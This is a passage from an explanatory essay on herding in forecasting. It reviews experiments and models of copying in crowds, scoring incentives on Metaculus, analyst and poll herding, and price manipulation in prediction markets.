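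Once copiers make up half the forecasts, the median can get stuck at any value. Suppose 100 forecasts are all at 20% when important news arrives. The 40 informed forecasters move to 60%, and the other 60 stay at 20%. The mean rises to 36%, but the median is still 20%. If those 60 copy the mean, it rises to 45.6% in the next round and 51.4% in the one after. If they copy the median, it stays at 20% indefinitely.

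Copiers also make a crowd look more united than its informed members are. If a share *c* of all forecasts repeat a mean that has already settled, the variance of the forecasts falls by the same share, with no gain in accuracy.

These illustrations count every forecast equally. Where a platform gives recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does by default, *c* should be the copiers' share of the total weight. This weighting helps if the 60 forecasts at 20% come from people who left months ago. If each of those counts half as much as a new one, they hold 30 of 70 units of weight and the median rises to 60%. The weighting doesn't help if the 60 are bots that resubmit the community prediction every day, because their forecasts are always recent.

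### Experiments on cascades

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model with two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*s. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six people in turn each saw one ball from it in private, then announced which urn they thought it came from, and earned money if they were right. Each ball therefore pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, and in theory one cascade in five should be wrong if people follow their own ball when the evidence is evenly split. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier announcements favoured one urn strongly enough to start a cascade. So people do set aside their own evidence to follow an unbroken run of other people's choices, though not always when in theory they should. This was easier than it would be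 in most forecasting, because everyone knew exactly how reliable everyone else's evidence was.

Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, had people answer two-choice questions one after another. Some could see how many earlier people had chosen each answer, and others couldn't. Those who could see the counts were right more often as individuals, but the majority in their groups was wrong more often. In a second experiment, with larger groups online, groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions when enough people answered in sequence, but wrong majorities tended to last on difficult questions.

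Copying can make individual members more accurate while making the majority less accurate. Suppose groups of five answer ten questions. When members answer without seeing one another's answers, three of the five get each question right, so individuals are right 60% of the time and the majority is always right. If they all copy the first answer instead, and it is right on seven of the ten questions, individuals and majorities are both right 70% of the time.

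### Experiments on sharing estimates

The best-known experiment on numerical estimates led to a dispute over this difference. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the number of murders in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' answers for two of the questions, saw the group's average for two, and saw everyone's individual answers for two. Each group got the questions and conditions in a random order. The students weren't paid for agreeing with one another, so any convergence came from people trying to be right.

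Many of the students guessed the wrong order of magnitude, and a few very high answers distorted the ordinary mean. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean of the first answers was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore worked with logarithms and used the geometric mean, which was 132 for this question.

Seeing others' estimates greatly reduced the spread of answers but barely changed the error of the group's average. It also moved the truth towards the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this by sorting each group's 12 estimates and giving the group 6 points if the truth lay between the two middle ones, fewer points the further out it lay, and none if it lay outside them all. Seeing others' estimates lowered this score by about one point, yet the students gained more confidence than when they answered alone. *Improving Collective Estimations Using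 Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger for crowds with a shared bias, whose answers cluster more tightly round the biased value after they see one another's estimates.

The drop was larger when students saw only the average than when they saw all the individual answers. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* also found that people follow a displayed average substantially more than a list of separate estimates. A platform that prominently shows a single aggregate forecast may therefore encourage more copying than one that shows the individual forecasts.

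Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalysed the data and found that the individual students had become more accurate and earned more, so their extra confidence was not obviously a mistake. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted that the individuals had improved but said this was to be expected, because the diversity prediction theorem implies that individual error must fall if the spread of estimates narrows and the group's error stays the same. They added that the students had stated their confidence before learning what they had earned. They worried that an outsider consulting such a group would see a range of confident opinions and conclude that the truth must lie somewhere within it.

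Both sides were right about their own question. Students in the experiment benefited from seeing the others' answers. The group's average became neither much better nor much worse, so "undermine" is a strong word for the effect on it. But anyone trying to judge how far to trust the average was worse off, because the range of answers had narrowed without the error shrinking.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola obtained a more favourable result in a larger experiment, published in 2017. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) gives a full account. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or calories on a plate. Everyone answered three times. In 13 decentralised networks of 40 people, each member had the same number of neighbours and saw the average of those neighbours' answers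 between rounds. In 13 centralised networks, also of 40, one person had far more connections than the others. The remaining 320 people answered alone in eight control groups.

In the decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%, compared with 3% in the control groups. Average individual error fell by 23%. Unlike in Zurich, the group estimates also became more accurate. The error of the mean fell by 10% and the error of the median by 12%. Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect such a gain.

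The mean improved because people with better first answers changed them less. Initial error and size of revision had a correlation of 0.41. This was partly because accurate people tended to start closer to their neighbours' average and had less distance to move, but the correlation was still 0.25 when the researchers held that distance constant. People who revise less have more influence on a group's final answer, so the groups moved towards their more accurate members. Where this pattern was stronger, the group's mean improved more (a correlation of −0.71 with the change in error, across 59 group answers).

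In the centralised networks, groups improved if the central person's first answer lay on the side of the truth and got worse if it lay on the other side. Overall, they were about as likely to get worse as to improve.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the identity that Rauhut and colleagues had used to the answers before and after an exchange. Subtracting one from the other gives:

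change in average individual error = change in the group's error + change in the spread

Suppose the mean of a group's answers has a squared error of 40 and the answers have a variance of 60. The average individual squared error is the sum of the two, 100. If exchanging answers raises the squared error of the mean to 60 but reduces the variance to 20, the average individual squared error falls to 80, so the members are more accurate on average even though the group's mean is less accurate.

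Pilgrim and Becker checked this in 2,236 group answers from six earlier papers, including those of Lorenz and Becker. The variance fell in 90% of cases and rose in 9%. The data fit the equation almost perfectly, as expected, because the equation is an identity. Their findings about individuals are more informative. In decentralised networks and open discussions, people who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group got worse. In centralised networks whose average got worse, revising improved people's answers no more often than chance. People who were especially accurate on other questions benefited about as often as everyone else.

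Which way a group's mean moves depends on who has influence. In Pilgrim and Becker's model, people repeatedly replace their answers with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The mean stays the same if everyone is equally influential, and otherwise moves towards the more influential people. This helps if they are more accurate and usually hurts if they are just closer to the crowd's existing average. The mean can also move too far towards accurate people, since even the best member of a group may be less accurate than the average of everyone's answers.

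In the decentralised networks, the accurate people were stubborn and so had somewhat more influence, whereas in the centralised ones, most of the influence belonged to one person whose accuracy was a matter of chance. A cascade is more extreme still, because the first few people determine everyone else's answer merely by going first. Pilgrim and Becker couldn't measure individual influence in most of the data, so they have not tested this part of their account directly.

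*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that the structure of a network can't explain the conflicting results by itself, because the shape of the first answers matters too. On the question about Switzerland's population density, for example, the students' initial median was 130 and their ordinary mean was 2,644. If they had all converged on that mean, they would have ended up much further from the truth than the median was, even with perfectly equal influence. On questions with milder skew, a median that starts too low can improve by moving up towards the mean, as Becker had predicted for decentralised networks.

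*The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) proves that sharing estimates can also make a crowd's numerical estimate more accurate but its yes-or-no vote on the same question less accurate. Suppose a jar holds 490 sweets and five people guess 300, 350, 400, 700 and 900. Their mean is 530 and their median is 400. Asked whether the jar holds more than 500, they vote three to two for no, which is correct. They then compare guesses and all settle on 510. The mean and median are now both closer to the truth, at 20 away, but all five people vote yes, which is wrong.

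The experiments also differ in whether everyone first answered alone. In Zurich and in Becker's networks, everyone did, so researchers could go back to those answers if the later ones were worse. In a cascade, and in Frey and van de Rijt's groups that could see the counts, only the first person answered without seeing anyone else's choice. Late arrivals on a forecasting platform are often like the later people in a cascade, since many see the aggregate before making their own forecast.

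The facts in these experiments didn't change between rounds, either. On a forecasting platform, news keeps arriving, and a habit that does little harm on a fixed question can slow the crowd down. Pilgrim and Becker derive that if a person's errors are independent of the group's, the weight she should give her own view is the variance of the group's error divided by the sum of the two variances. If her error has a variance of 1 and the group's average has a variance of 0.25, she should give her own view a weight of 20% and the group's 80%. This works well for a single forecast, but if all the members keep using the same weights as news comes in, the mean covers only a fifth of the remaining distance in each round, just as if 80% of them were copiers. A forecaster should give the crowd less weight when it hasn't yet taken in the news, but she can't tell from the aggregate alone whether it has.

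## Herding in forecasting tournaments and among professional forecasters

The volunteers in the laboratory experiments earned money for being right. People who forecast in tournaments or for a living may also want a place on a leaderboard, a prize, a client or a promotion. Depending on which of these they want, reporting a forecast closer to the crowd's than their own belief, or further from it, can benefit them.

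### What scores pay a copier

Metaculus's baseline score compares each forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question, it is a log score rescaled so that 50% earns 0 and complete certainty in the right answer earns 100. Suppose half of a large crowd puts an event at 70% and the other half at 90%, so the community prediction is 80%. One forecaster does some research and correctly concludes that the chance is 95%. Another reads only the question's title and submits 80%.

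| Forecaster | Expected baseline score | Expected peer score |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher (95%) | 71.4 | 10.9 |
| Copier (80%) | 57.8 | 1.5 |

The copier earns about four-fifths of the researcher's baseline score but only a seventh of her peer score. Copying also takes seconds, and the baseline leaderboard rewards answering many questions, so a copier who answers 200 questions like this one will finish far ahead of a researcher who answers 50.

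Anyone who copies the mean of a crowd whose members disagree gets a small but positive peer score whatever happens. In the example, the score is 0.8 if the event happens and 14.4 if it doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove a similar result for the Brier score and conclude that someone who knows nothing about a question should copy the crowd's average rather than leave it blank.

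Sempere and Lawsen were writing about an older Metaculus points system. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that a newcomer who copied the median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community prediction. Metaculus has since replaced that system, and credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind peer scores. But its staff acknowledged in *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores, New Leaderboard* that constant copying would still earn a high baseline score, though hiding the community prediction at first reduces the problem somewhat. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which normally count only the forecast standing when the community prediction is revealed, so copying it afterward doesn't improve the score.

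A badly designed scoring rule can also push a whole crowd in one direction without any copying, and averaging the forecasts can't remove that shared error. In 2021, Good Judgment Open and several similar platforms averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after a question opens, and that otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as no. If the event happens, a forecaster's answer *p* for the first two weeks determines her whole score. If it doesn't, those weeks count for only 2/52 of it. Her expected score from that answer is therefore 0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* is 74%. Sempere and Lawsen thought that the early forecasts on one question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, were too high for this reason, though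 they doubted that anyone was inflating them deliberately.

### Prizes for the top few places

Prizes for the best forecasters discourage copying. Suppose ten people forecast whether an event will happen, and the most accurate wins $1,000, split evenly if there is a tie. All ten believe the chance is 80%. If they all say so, each gets $100. If one of them says 81% instead, she wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, which is worth $800 on average. If she says 79%, she wins whenever it doesn't happen, which is worth $200 on average, still more than she would get by agreeing.

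Sempere and Lawsen simulated a less extreme case, a tournament with five questions about quantities, 30 other players and a forecaster who knew the exact probability distribution for every question. When she reported these distributions honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The last two figures slightly overstate the benefit, because they are the best results from many distortions that the researchers tried. Distorting one forecast helped much less when there were ten or more questions, so the problem mainly affects short tournaments.

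Prizes also give people a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. The organisers of an AI progress tournament with $50,000 in prizes eventually required each participant to leave at least three comments.

Exaggeration can nevertheless make the crowd's average more accurate. Suppose public evidence suggests that an economy will grow by 2%. Each of a very large number of economists also has a private estimate, which is as reliable as the public evidence and has an independent error. If the private estimates average 4%, growth will be very close to 4%, because their errors cancel out. But each economist sees only her own estimate and reasonably gives it the same weight as the public evidence, so the average honest forecast is 3%. The public evidence gets half the weight in that average,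 although it should get almost none once all the private estimates are known.

When only the closest forecast wins, an economist who stays near 2% along with many others will have to share the prize if she is right, so she leans towards her private estimate. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) shows that in such a contest the average of the exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest forecasts from the same people.

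### Reputation

A forecaster who wants to look well informed has a reason to stay close to the consensus, unlike one who is trying to win a contest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modeled this incentive, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) combined their model with a model of forecasting contests.

Suppose public evidence points to growth of 2% and an economist's private estimate is 4%. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 3%. Her clients know the public evidence, so if they assume she is honest, they can infer her private estimate from her forecast. When the growth figure comes out, they will judge her by how close that estimate was. She expects growth of 3%, so she wants them to think her private estimate was 3%. She therefore forecasts 2.5%, the average of 3% and the public 2%.

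Clients who understand that a forecaster shades her forecasts towards what everyone expects will stop taking her figures at face value. In the pure reputation model, she can then credibly tell them only whether her private evidence points above or below that expectation, not by how much. Her wish to seem accurate therefore makes her forecasts less informative. The problem disappears if there is no public information, because then she has nothing to shade her forecasts towards.

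The table applies Marinovic and colleagues' formula to the example. Honest economists give their private estimates a weight of 50%. In a pure contest, the weight *a* satisfies *a*² + *a* = 1, so it is about 62%. In the last row, reputation accounts for a third of what the economists care about and the contest for the rest. The errors are in units of the private estimates' error variance.

| Motive | Weight on private estimate | Average forecast if growth is 4% | Expected squared error of one forecast | Expected squared error of the average |
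|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest only | 62% | 3.24% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Honest reporting | 50% | 3.00% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Contest and reputation | 37% | 2.73% | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Honesty produces the best individual forecasts, while the contest produces the best average. Concern for reputation makes both worse.

An older model, from Scharfstein and Stein (1990), gives a different reason to imitate. It assumes that well-informed people tend to receive similar signals, so a forecaster who disagrees with an earlier one looks badly informed. To avoid this, she may ignore her own evidence completely. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation model in a laboratory. People reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, as the model predicts, but some of their other behaviour didn't fit the standard theory.

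Many economists give a range of probabilities as well as a single figure, and herding affects both. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* models experts who care partly about resembling one another, which leads them to report central values that are too similar and to overstate their uncertainty. For example, an expert who expects inflation of 3%, give or take half a point, might report 2.7%, give or take 0.7, when her colleagues are near 2%. Readers would then overestimate how much the forecasters agree and underestimate how confident each one is.

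The paper fits this model to surveys by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and estimates that experts put about 19% of their effort into being similar. This share rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis, then rose again until 2019. The estimate depends on the model being right, and reputation doesn't easily explain it, because the Philadelphia survey doesn't publish forecasters' names. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in this anonymous survey varied more than those in a survey with names. Anonymity may free people to disagree, although they also report that many forecasters seem to send the same figures to both kinds of survey.

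### What Metaculus data show

The analysis that found ten Metaculus forecasters to be nearly as reliable as thirty also tested for herding, using 626 yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year. If newcomers mostly repeat the median, the middle half of the forecasts should get narrower as the crowd grows, but it was on average 21 percentage points wide with 8, 16 and 32 forecasters. The median also moved by about 7 points on average when the crowd doubled from 8 to 16 forecasters, and again from 16 to 32.

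This is evidence that herding doesn't get worse as more people join, but it can't rule out a steady amount of copying. If a fifth of forecasters always copied the median, the range covered by the middle half of forecasts would be roughly 28% narrower than without them (assuming bell-shaped forecasts), and the narrowing would be about the same with 8 forecasters as with 32. Some evidence of copying emerged in the discussion that followed the analysis. Forecasters chose the exact median unusually often on questions where it was not a multiple of five, which their preference for round numbers wouldn't explain.

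In *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction* (2023), Metaculus employee nikos measured what each user added by recomputing the community prediction without that user and comparing its Brier score with the original. More than 90% of contributions changed the score by no more than 2%. The average contribution improved the score slightly, even though the average user made it slightly worse. This is possible because a small number of users make a large share of the forecasts, and those who had answered at least 100 questions improved the score on average.

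Some forecasts almost identical to the community prediction changed its score by more than 10%. As an explanation, nikos suggests that these forecasts make the median slower to move when news arrives, which can help or hurt. Users also seemed to forecast closer to the community prediction as they gained experience. They may have been copying more or have become better forecasters. The analysis was exploratory and included no statistical tests.

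Removing forecasters one at a time also misses much of the error that copiers cause together. If 60 of 100 forecasters copy an outdated median of 20%, removing any one of them leaves the crowd's median at 20%, so each appears to have no effect. The method misses indirect influence too, because if one person's early forecast persuades twenty others, removing her forecast leaves theirs in the data.

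Sharing information can work well when people have a reason to share all of it. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, put many of its forecasters into teams that discussed questions online. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, reported that the teams were 23% more accurate than individuals working alone. Sempere and Lawsen note that the project credits its success to teamwork, selecting good forecasters, training them and combining their forecasts well. Team members could exchange articles and arguments as well as probabilities, and had less reason to hide them than rivals for a prize do. However, the 23% figure doesn't measure how independent the members' remaining errors were.

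### Analysts and economists

Stock analysts publish forecasts of company earnings under their own names, so their records are a good place to look for reputational herding. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, studied forecasts from 1987 to 2004 and found that the typical error was 3 to 10 times as large as the disagreement between analysts. They argued that only copying could explain this, because honest analysts with such poor information should have disagreed much more.

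Marinovic and colleagues disagree because honest forecasters with weak private information also stay close to what everyone knows. In their model, the ratio of error to disagreement among honest forecasters is 1/√*w*, where *w* is the weight that private information deserves. If that weight is 11%, errors are 3 times as large as disagreement even though nobody copies. A ratio of 10 would require a weight of only 1%, which is harder to believe. But an unforeseen recession would also raise the ratio, because it would increase everyone's errors without changing how much they had disagreed.

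Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, introduced a test that avoids this problem. An honest analyst who reports the median of her beliefs should be too high half the time and too low half the time, even when her forecast is above the consensus. If she has pulled her forecast down towards the consensus, it will be too high less than half the time. The test calculates how often forecasts above the consensus are too high and how often those below it are too low, then averages the two rates. These illustrative figures show why it uses both.

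| Situation | Forecasts above the consensus that are too high | Forecasts below the consensus that are too low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Honest forecasts, then an unexpected boom | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Herding | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Exaggeration | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A boom makes everyone's forecast too low, but its effects on forecasts above the consensus and forecasts below it cancel. Shared information doesn't distort the result either, since an honest forecast should have even odds of being too high whether or not a colleague read the same report. Bernhardt and colleagues found no herding, and found that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their own private information, most of all when they had little information. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) used the same test in *Do German security analysts herd?* and also found that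 analysts moved away from the consensus.

Economists seem to do the same. Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* collected from 1972 to 2004. They estimated that the forecasters gave their private information a weight of 27%, about twice the 13% it should have had. This fits the contest theory, but overconfidence would produce the same result, because people who overrate their own evidence also give it too much weight.

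*Herding in the foreign exchange market*, by Allayioti and Garratt, covers the longest recent record. It studies forecasts for nine currencies against the dollar up to December 2024, most of them with about 40 to 50 forecasters at a time. On Bernhardt and colleagues' test, 77% of forecasters scored on the side of exaggeration, compared with the half expected if everyone were honest. A different test checked whether forecasters who were above the consensus later lowered their forecasts. They did in nearly nine cases out of ten, which seemed to show herding, but the share fell to less than half when Allayioti and Garratt used an older consensus, which forecasters were more likely to have seen.

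The second test can indicate herding where there is none. Suppose a forecaster whose forecasts usually match the consensus carelessly submits one that is five points too high. Next month she corrects the error, and her forecast moves back towards the consensus even though she never looked at it. Noise can also look like deliberate exaggeration on Bernhardt and colleagues' test, because a forecast that is above the consensus only by mistake will usually turn out too high. These data were very noisy. At horizons of one to six months, nearly all the forecasters did worse than a simple prediction of no change.

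Some evidence still points to herding. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses a model in which a fall in the number of analysts makes their forecasts spread out if they want to resemble one another, and move closer together if they want to stand out. Forecast changes after brokerage mergers, which reduce the number of analysts, gave strong evidence of an incentive to herd. Several studies reviewed by Marinovic and colleagues found more herding among inexperienced analysts, who still have to build a reputation. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) finds strong herding among analysts who have just changed employer. Analysts could have an incentive to herd and still exaggerate on average, if competition or overconfidence has a larger effect.

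None of this shows that professional forecasters make independent errors. Bernhardt and colleagues' test compares what analysts report with what they should believe given their evidence, regardless of where that evidence came from. The car analysts who all trusted one faulty trade report would pass the test if they reported their beliefs honestly.

### Election polls

Polls allow a more direct test, because we can calculate how much they should differ by chance. If a pollster interviews 1,000 randomly chosen people in a tied two-party race, the lead it reports has a standard error of about 3.2 points. About a third of such polls should show one party ahead by more than three points. The probability that twenty of them would all show smaller leads by luck alone is about 1 in 4,400. If that happened, some of the pollsters may have withheld an odd result, or adjusted their methods until it looked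 more like everyone else's.

Real polls, however, are not simple random samples. Many pollsters weight their samples so that respondents' past votes match the last election result. Since most people vote for the same party again, this removes much of the random variation between polls without any copying. A fair test for herding therefore has to calculate how much polls should vary under the methods pollsters actually used. Pollsters who make the same adjustments can also share a bias. Before Britain's 2015 general election, nearly all the final polls put the two main parties within two points of each other, but the Conservatives won by more than six. The polling industry's inquiry mainly blamed unrepresentative samples but said it could not rule out herding.

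### The case for deferring to the crowd

Copying other forecasters is often the right choice for someone who has ten minutes for a question and only wants an accurate belief. Knowing when other people are better informed is also a useful skill, and a tournament that prevented people from deferring to others could not measure it.

*Balancing Act* reports this trade-off among stock analysts who lacked some competitors' access to private information. Those who herded made more accurate forecasts, but share prices reacted less to them, which suggests that investors learned less from them. Herding would help an investor who consulted only one of these analysts, but an investor who averaged twenty of their forecasts would want each analyst to contribute new information.

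Critics of deference sometimes compare it to a stock market in which everybody buys index funds and nobody researches individual companies. Defenders reply that forecasters defer only to the extent that they expect the crowd to be more reliable than they are. If too many people copy, the community prediction gets worse, and forecasters have less reason to defer to it. In principle, this limits copying, but only if forecasters find out reasonably soon that the crowd was wrong and are rewarded for beating it. On a question that won't resolve for twenty years, forecasters who copy may never be penalized for it, and those who disagree may have to wait just as long to be proved right.

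## Herding in prediction markets

On Metaculus, a user who copies the community prediction adds a forecast that helps keep the median where it is. In a prediction market, someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade and so doesn't affect it, while someone who thinks the price is wrong can expect to profit from trades that move it towards their own view.

If traders all partly defer to the market price to the same degree, their deference doesn't move the price by itself, but it leaves less money to counter other influences on it. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and a trader's own research suggests a 50% chance of the event. If she weights the price and her research equally, she values the contract at 40 cents. If her bet is proportional to the gap between her valuation and the price, she buys half as much as she would based on her research alone. Traders who think the price is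 too high cut their bets in the same way, so the two sides still balance at 30 cents.

### Why a moving price prevents simple cascades

In the earlier example of a bill in parliament, each person had a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and two yes answers were enough to start a cascade. Suppose the same people trade a contract that pays $1 if the bill passes. If the price stays at 50 cents however they trade, a cascade starts as before.

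Now suppose a market maker (a dealer or program that quotes the price) raises the price after each purchase to reflect the signal behind it. After two purchases, the contract costs 84.5 cents. A third trader with a "no" signal values it at only 70 cents, so she sells, whereas with a "yes" signal she would buy. Her trade therefore reveals her signal, and the price keeps incorporating new information.

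*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that traders do not herd when their only private information is about whether a piece of news is good or bad for the asset's value. The price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed, so a trader's only advantage is her own signal, and she does best by acting on it.

Herding can return when the market maker is also unsure whether there is any news. Suppose a few people have heard that the bill's sponsor made a deal, but have only unreliable signals about whether it won enough votes. The market maker doesn't know about the deal and assumes most trades mean little, so after two of these people buy, the price rises only to 55 cents. A third person who has heard about the deal realises the purchases probably came from others like her. Even if her own signal is negative, she may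 value the contract at nearly 70 cents, so she buys. Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort the price, because the market maker discounts trades made during the herding.

The price can be badly wrong for a time when traders face a third uncertainty, about how well informed the other traders are. Purchases by many well-informed people can look the same as purchases by poorly informed people who are copying the first two buyers. Traders in real prediction markets often face all three uncertainties at once, since they seldom know whom they are trading with or what that person has heard.

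Even the simplest version of the theory gives no reason to expect a market to correct shared mistakes, because it assumes that the errors in traders' signals are independent. Traders who had all read the same mistaken vote count would push the price towards the wrong answer.

### Laboratory markets

In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, Cipriani and Guarino (2005) tested the theory with students in New York and London. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and 12 traders took turns drawing a coloured chip that indicated the right value 70% of the time. Each then announced whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In some sessions the price stayed at 50, and in others it moved after every trade according to the theory.

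The table covers the turns in which earlier traders had favoured one side by at least two trades and the next trader's chip pointed to the other side.

| What the trader did | Fixed price (58 turns) | Moving price (66 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the earlier traders | 52% | 12% |
| Didn't trade | 26% | 42% |
| Followed their own chip | 22% | 46% |

Even the remaining 12% may not have been imitating anyone. With a moving price, 10% of traders went against their own chip when buyers and sellers were balanced, so there was nobody to follow. When two of the students set the prices, herding was also much rarer than with a fixed price.

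But the market lost information in other ways. Some traders sat out, so the price didn't reflect their chips. They did this more often as the price approached 0 or 100, possibly because they then stood to lose more. Others did the opposite of herding: when their chip agreed with the earlier trades, 19% of traders still bet against both. The final price was on average 12 points from where it would have been if everyone had followed their chips, and in 14% of rounds it was more than 30 points away.

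Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, ran a similar experiment online with more than 6,400 people, usually in groups of 20. When prices could move, a run of identical choices didn't make the next person more likely to copy them, except after unusually long runs in one version. Yet only 50% to 70% of people followed their own signal. In the version that required everyone to trade, the final price in three-quarters of the groups was more than 20% away from the price justified by all the signals. The average gap grew as more people traded.

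These prices were too moderate, whereas herding would have made them too extreme. People who bet against an extreme price may have suspected that earlier traders had made mistakes. Such bets were profitable on average in the version where traders could not sit out. Among the academic fields Drehmann and colleagues compared, physicists followed the theory most closely and earned the least, while psychologists followed it least and earned the most.

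The participants also included 267 management consultants, who behaved much like everyone else. In a later experiment with financial professionals, *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2008), Cipriani and Guarino again found little herding when the price adjusted and traders knew there was news. When traders were unsure whether there was news, herding increased, as Avery and Zemsky had predicted, though by less than the theory implies. Betting against the trend also disappeared.

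These results are good evidence that a moving price stops the simplest kind of cascade. They don't rule out bubbles, because each person in Drehmann and colleagues' markets could trade only once. In a real market, a trader may buy at a price she considers too high because she expects to sell later at a higher one.

### What happens when a price moves for no reason

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't see traders' private information, but they can move a price at random and check whether the change lasts. It should last if other traders treat the new price as evidence about the event.

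Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested whether bets could manipulate the odds at racetracks, where the odds depend on how much money is bet on each horse. Camerer placed bets of $500 or $1,000, then cancelled them, and compared the horses with others that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and seemed to attract a little more money to the same horses, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Camerer attributes this to some bettors treating the bets as information while others didn't, so that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

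*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) found much more persistent effects on Manifold, where people trade in a currency called mana. At the time, users could donate their winnings to charity but couldn't withdraw them as cash. For each of 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. The markets had an average of 27 traders, and no bet cost more than 200 mana, or about $2.

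| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered prices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 |

After two months, more than half the gap remained, although the bets had contained no information. Rasooly and Rozzi then repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time pushing prices by 4 points. The gap again shrank substantially, but the raised prices were still higher on average on each of the six days with data from all the markets.

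The traders may have recognised that the price was wrong but been unwilling to risk enough money to correct it fully, which would not be herding. In Rasooly and Rozzi's own simulation, 11 traders who learned nothing from the price undid only about 40% of a push, because each was wary of making a large bet. Traders who replaced their beliefs with the price undid none of it. The real markets had undone 44% after 60 days, which is compatible with no herding at all, although the simulated figure depends heavily on the number of traders and how much money they have. Camerer's experiment is less ambiguous because cancelling a bet takes its money out of the odds, so any lasting effect must come from how other people reacted.

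Differences between Manifold markets provide better evidence of herding. About 9% of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find another forecast. In those markets, prices recovered from 47% of the push within a week, compared with 23% in the others. We would expect this if traders rely on the price when they have nothing else to consult, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.096), and questions popular enough to appear on both sites may differ in other ways. Prices also recovered faster in markets with above-median numbers of traders, by 33% of the push compared with 17% in the others.

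If traders corrected the Manifold price by looking at Metaculus, they made it more accurate but less independent of Metaculus. Someone who averaged the two forecasts would then count some of the same evidence twice.

All these markets were cheap to move, and larger ones might behave differently. An earlier experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, found that prices soon returned to near their old levels, but it involved only 15 bets in two related markets. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price change of the same size would last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to reverse and look more like an informed trader's bet. They haven't tested this, and large markets also attract more people looking for pricing mistakes.

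### A model of traders who lean on the price

In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump to win the US presidential election, temporarily raising Trump's odds on the prediction market Polymarket. Other traders had to decide whether such a large bet reflected superior information or just a strong opinion, which is the third uncertainty in Avery and Zemsky's theory. Trump won, but we can't tell from one result whether the trader had superior information.

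Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated markets with one such "whale", a trader with a large share of all the money and a fixed, mistaken view. In each round, the other 100 traders receive a noisy signal of the event's true probability and combine it with their previous valuation. In the version with herding, each then gives a weight *h* to the market price:

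new valuation = (1 − *h*) × own estimate + *h* × price

Without herding, a whale shifts the price by its share of the money multiplied by its error. A whale with 40% of the money that overestimates the probability by 10 percentage points would raise the price by 4 points. In the simulations, a whale needed about 40% of the money to have a meaningful effect.

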